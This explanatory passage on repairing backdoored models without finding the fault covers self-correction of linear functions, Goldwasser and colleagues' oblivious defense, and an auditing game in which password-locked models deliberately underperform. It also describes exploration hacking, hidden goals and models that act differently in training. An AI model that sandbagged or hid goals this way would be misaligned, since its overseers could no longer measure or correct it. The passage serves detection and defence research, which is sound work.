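The defender in the backdoor game has to recognise trigger inputs. Often she only wants the right answer to such an input, and she can sometimes get it from a faulty program without learning where the fault is. This kind of repair has to work wherever the fault is, so a hider gains nothing by choosing the hardest place to search.

### Correcting a program by asking it something else

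A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs, as when f multiplies by 7. To keep the number of inputs finite, we wrap numbers round at 101, as hours do at 12, so 7 × 20 = 140 becomes 39. Suppose an attacker has altered a program that multiplies by 7 so that it gives wrong answers to some inputs, possibly including 20.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to recover the right answer for an input x without running the program on x itself. The user draws a random number r, runs the program to get f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second from the first. With x = 20 and r = 90, x + r is 110, which wraps round to 9 modulo 101. The program returns 63 for 9 and 24 for 90, so f(20) is 63 − 24 = 39.

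Because r is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so is x + r. Each query taken alone is uniformly random, so the attacker can't aim a fault at x. If 1% of the program's values are wrong, each query has a 1% chance of hitting one, and a trial errs at most 2% of the time. The majority of three independent trials is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of at most

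3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With five trials it is below 0.01%.

This bound holds for every x, including one the attacker corrupted. In the search games, a good average helped the searcher little against a hider who could choose where to hide. Here, the user's random draw makes the average a guaranteed minimum.

The method needs the program to answer each query separately. Subtracting one query from the other gives x, so a program that still had the first query in memory when answering the second could recognise the input it was supposed to get wrong and adjust its answer. The user would have to reset the program between queries, or send them to two copies that can't communicate.

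The correction works only if fewer than a quarter of the program's values are wrong. Beyond that, a single trial may fail more than half the time, and the program may be equally close to two different linear functions. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a method that tolerates almost as many errors in a harder setting, where inputs are strings of 0s and 1s and x + r may not be a valid input. The number of queries in this setting grows roughly with the logarithm of the string's length.

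The user can run a tester to check that the program is close enough to linear. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld pair each corrector with a tester. For linear functions, the tester draws random u and v and checks whether f(u) + f(v) equals f(u + v). If at least 2% of these checks would fail, the program has less than a 5% chance of passing 150 in a row. If fewer than 2% would fail, the program differs from some linear function on less than 4% of inputs. But a program that multiplies by 8 everywhere passes every check, so the user also needs a few answers she knows to be right.

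### Repairing a whole model or a single answer

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the researchers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable, later helped to apply the idea of removal without detection to machine learning. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the seller has hidden in it a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. The authority may have no way to find the list. The paper compares the remedy to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

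Many models have a low average error on the same task, and an attacker can pick whichever suits him. A secure repair has to give essentially the same result whichever he picks. The defender can check the average error herself on a random sample of correctly labelled cases. She needs no other assumption about the suspect model, but she does have to assume something about the correct answers, for instance that they are close to a linear function.

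Global mitigation produces a complete clean model. Local mitigation takes one input and produces only the answer a clean model would give to it, which can require far fewer resources. Either method must require fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could just replace the suspect one.

| Correct answers are close to | Repair | What the suspect model must achieve | What the repair guarantees |
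|---|---|---|---|
| A "heavy" function of n bits | Global | Mean squared error of at most τ²/36 | A new model with low average error, nearly independent of the attacker's choice |
| A linear function of n numbers | Local | Error below δ/(20n) on most inputs | Error of at most δ on any input |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Local | Error below δ divided by roughly (nd²)^d on most inputs | Error of at most δ on any input |

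The guarantees can fail, but the probability of failure shrinks rapidly as the defender does more work. For the two local repairs, the error on any input is measured against a clean reference function that doesn't depend on the suspect model.

The global repair uses the fact that every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. A parity is 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of certain chosen bits are set. A function is heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size. Suppose the correct function is heavy with τ = 0.3, and the suspect model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025. The model's weights then differ from the correct function's by at most 0.1, so parities with nonzero weight in the correct function have weights of at least 0.2 in size in the model, and all others have at most 0.1. A known algorithm finds the parities with large weights by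 querying the model. The defender keeps this list of parities, discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples. The list is the same whatever the attacker did, so the attacker's choices don't affect the new model.

Heavy functions include small decision trees, for which this can be much faster than any known way of learning from random examples. However, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is very accurate. For trees that read at most 4 of 16 bits, the model can be wrong on at most 7 of the 65,536 possible inputs. For yes-or-no answers, the permitted error rate is never above 0.7%, so the theorem wouldn't cover the tax authority's model, which has an error rate of 10%.

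Repairing linear functions locally is similar to the original trick, but the inputs are now points in a bounded region of space, and x + r may lie outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a line with x, chosen so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender asks the model for its values at both points and extends the line through those values to estimate the value at x. The defender then repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

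In many dimensions the two points are usually far from x and close to each other, so a small error in either value tilts the line and grows by a factor of order n by the time the line reaches x. If a model estimates house prices from 100 features, guaranteeing every estimate to within $1,000 requires a suspect model accurate to within 50 cents on most houses. The correct prices must also be that close to a linear function. The attacker can still decide where within the $1,000 margin the estimate falls. A second version of the method removes any systematic bias if the noise in the correct labels is harmless, but it needs some labelled examples.

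The error grows far more for polynomials, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of this growth is unavoidable if the repair must recover the true function at every point. For example, in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the zero function and (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of the volume, but by 1 at the centre. A suspect model that outputs zero everywhere is an accurate copy of either function, so querying it can't show whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1.

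Unlike the guarantee in the backdoor game, this one holds even when the attacker chooses the input, because the defender's protection comes from her own random draw. The backdoor game assumed that the trigger was chosen at random, which is a poor description of a deceptive model. Randomly altering an input and taking a vote, as one of the certified monitors in section 6 does, doesn't offer the same protection, because all of the queries stay near x and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

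### Why language models are not known to qualify

To correct a language model in this way, a defender would have to turn a prompt into several others, each of which looks like a random ordinary prompt, and then work out the right answer to the original from the answers to the others. Subtraction does this for multiplication by 7, but there is no known rule for a customer's request to recommend a cloud provider, and the answers to unrelated prompts don't determine which recommendation is right.

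Rewording the prompt wouldn't be enough. A model that promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers would probably do so however they phrased the question, just as an attacker can corrupt every input near x. If enterprise customers send 30% of the requests and the model misleads all of them, at least 30% of its answers are wrong, which is also more than the quarter that can be corrected even for a linear function.

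The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all bit strings or over a simple region of space, and ordinary text is distributed very differently. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether wider families of functions that are common in real data allow a similar repair. Some functions don't. For example, if the correct answers were independent coin tosses, the answers to other inputs would give no information about the answer to x, and repairing the model would take about as many examples as learning the function from scratch. Useful answers to prompts have much more structure than coin tosses, but it isn't known whether that structure makes repair possible.

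### Training a model to stop underperforming

The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it further on correct answers and hope that this removes whatever makes it underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this on models that deliberately underperform, though its main aim was to detect them. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored lower on some tests than they could, and a password restored their performance, showing that they still had the ability. Without the password, a second team had to identify the underperforming models.

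The table gives the second team's probability that each model was a sandbagger. In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and fitting probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
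| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling all five harmless. The scoring rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger, which probably pushed some of the numbers up. But the team wrote in its first report that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

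Behavioural tests caused most of the false alarms. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew behaved just like a small reference model that the team knew to be harmless, but they mistook its errors for sandbagging because they had expected it to do better. The team also tried various system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether scores would jump. Many raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as those of the sandbaggers.

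Probes did somewhat better, but the team didn't trust Cedar's elevated scores (see section 4) enough to act on them. The probes also gave one avoidable false alarm. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with the larger, more varied set the team used later.

In the second phase, the team trained models on a single test question with a worked answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This raised Cedar's score on every test above the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak for the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

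The training still gave false alarms when used to detect sandbaggers. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the small reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example. Even Oak's 35-point gain is hard to interpret. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the gain may be ability that the training added or brought out, rather than ability Oak had been hiding.

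None of this matters if the purpose is to find out what a model can do. A detector has to distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones, but training only has to ensure that neither kind underperforms. If training improves a harmless model's score, it makes the measurement more accurate and doesn't raise a false alarm. The researchers therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests themselves to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

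### What the training needs

This repair requires someone to supply correct answers for the right task. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed broadly. Training Oak on a reasoning question improved its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. If a model underperforms on only one kind of task, training on other tasks can leave the problem in place. The developer has to know which tasks to cover, so the repair depends to some extent on where the fault is.

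Open-ended work such as research may have no correct answers to train on. The developer could instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's attempts. But the model must sometimes produce a good attempt for training to reward. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a good one. A model could deliberately keep its good attempts this rare, which researchers call exploration hacking.

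Training without correct answers to the tests worked less well. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but here no model improved and most test scores fell. The researchers also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever made a model underperform. The best noise level raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, but the effect was too inconsistent to rely on.

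The model also has to learn from the answers in the intended way. It might instead learn to do well only when it seems to be in training. Experiments on Cedar and Oak couldn't test this properly, because their makers had directly trained them to underperform, and the models may have had no reason of their own to do so. The researchers warn that a model that sandbags to protect a goal could be harder to repair.

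### Why a recovered score does not rule out a hidden goal

A hidden goal might lead a model to underperform on a test, among other things. Suppose a model wants to promote Bird Labs and deliberately fails a hacking test because it expects developers to restrict capable hackers. Training it on correct answers may make it pass the test, but those answers have nothing to do with Bird Labs, so it may go on promoting Bird Labs.

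A hidden goal could even cause the recovery, since a model trying to preserve its goal might start answering correctly to avoid further failures, which would lead to more training that could change the goal. If the score is equally likely to recover with or without a hidden goal, the recovery is not evidence either way.

The model has at least the ability its score shows, which is useful to know when testing for a dangerous ability, but it may have more. In the game, the researchers could compare the score with the model's performance when given the password. The developer of a real model has no password, so she can't tell whether the training recovered all of the hidden ability.
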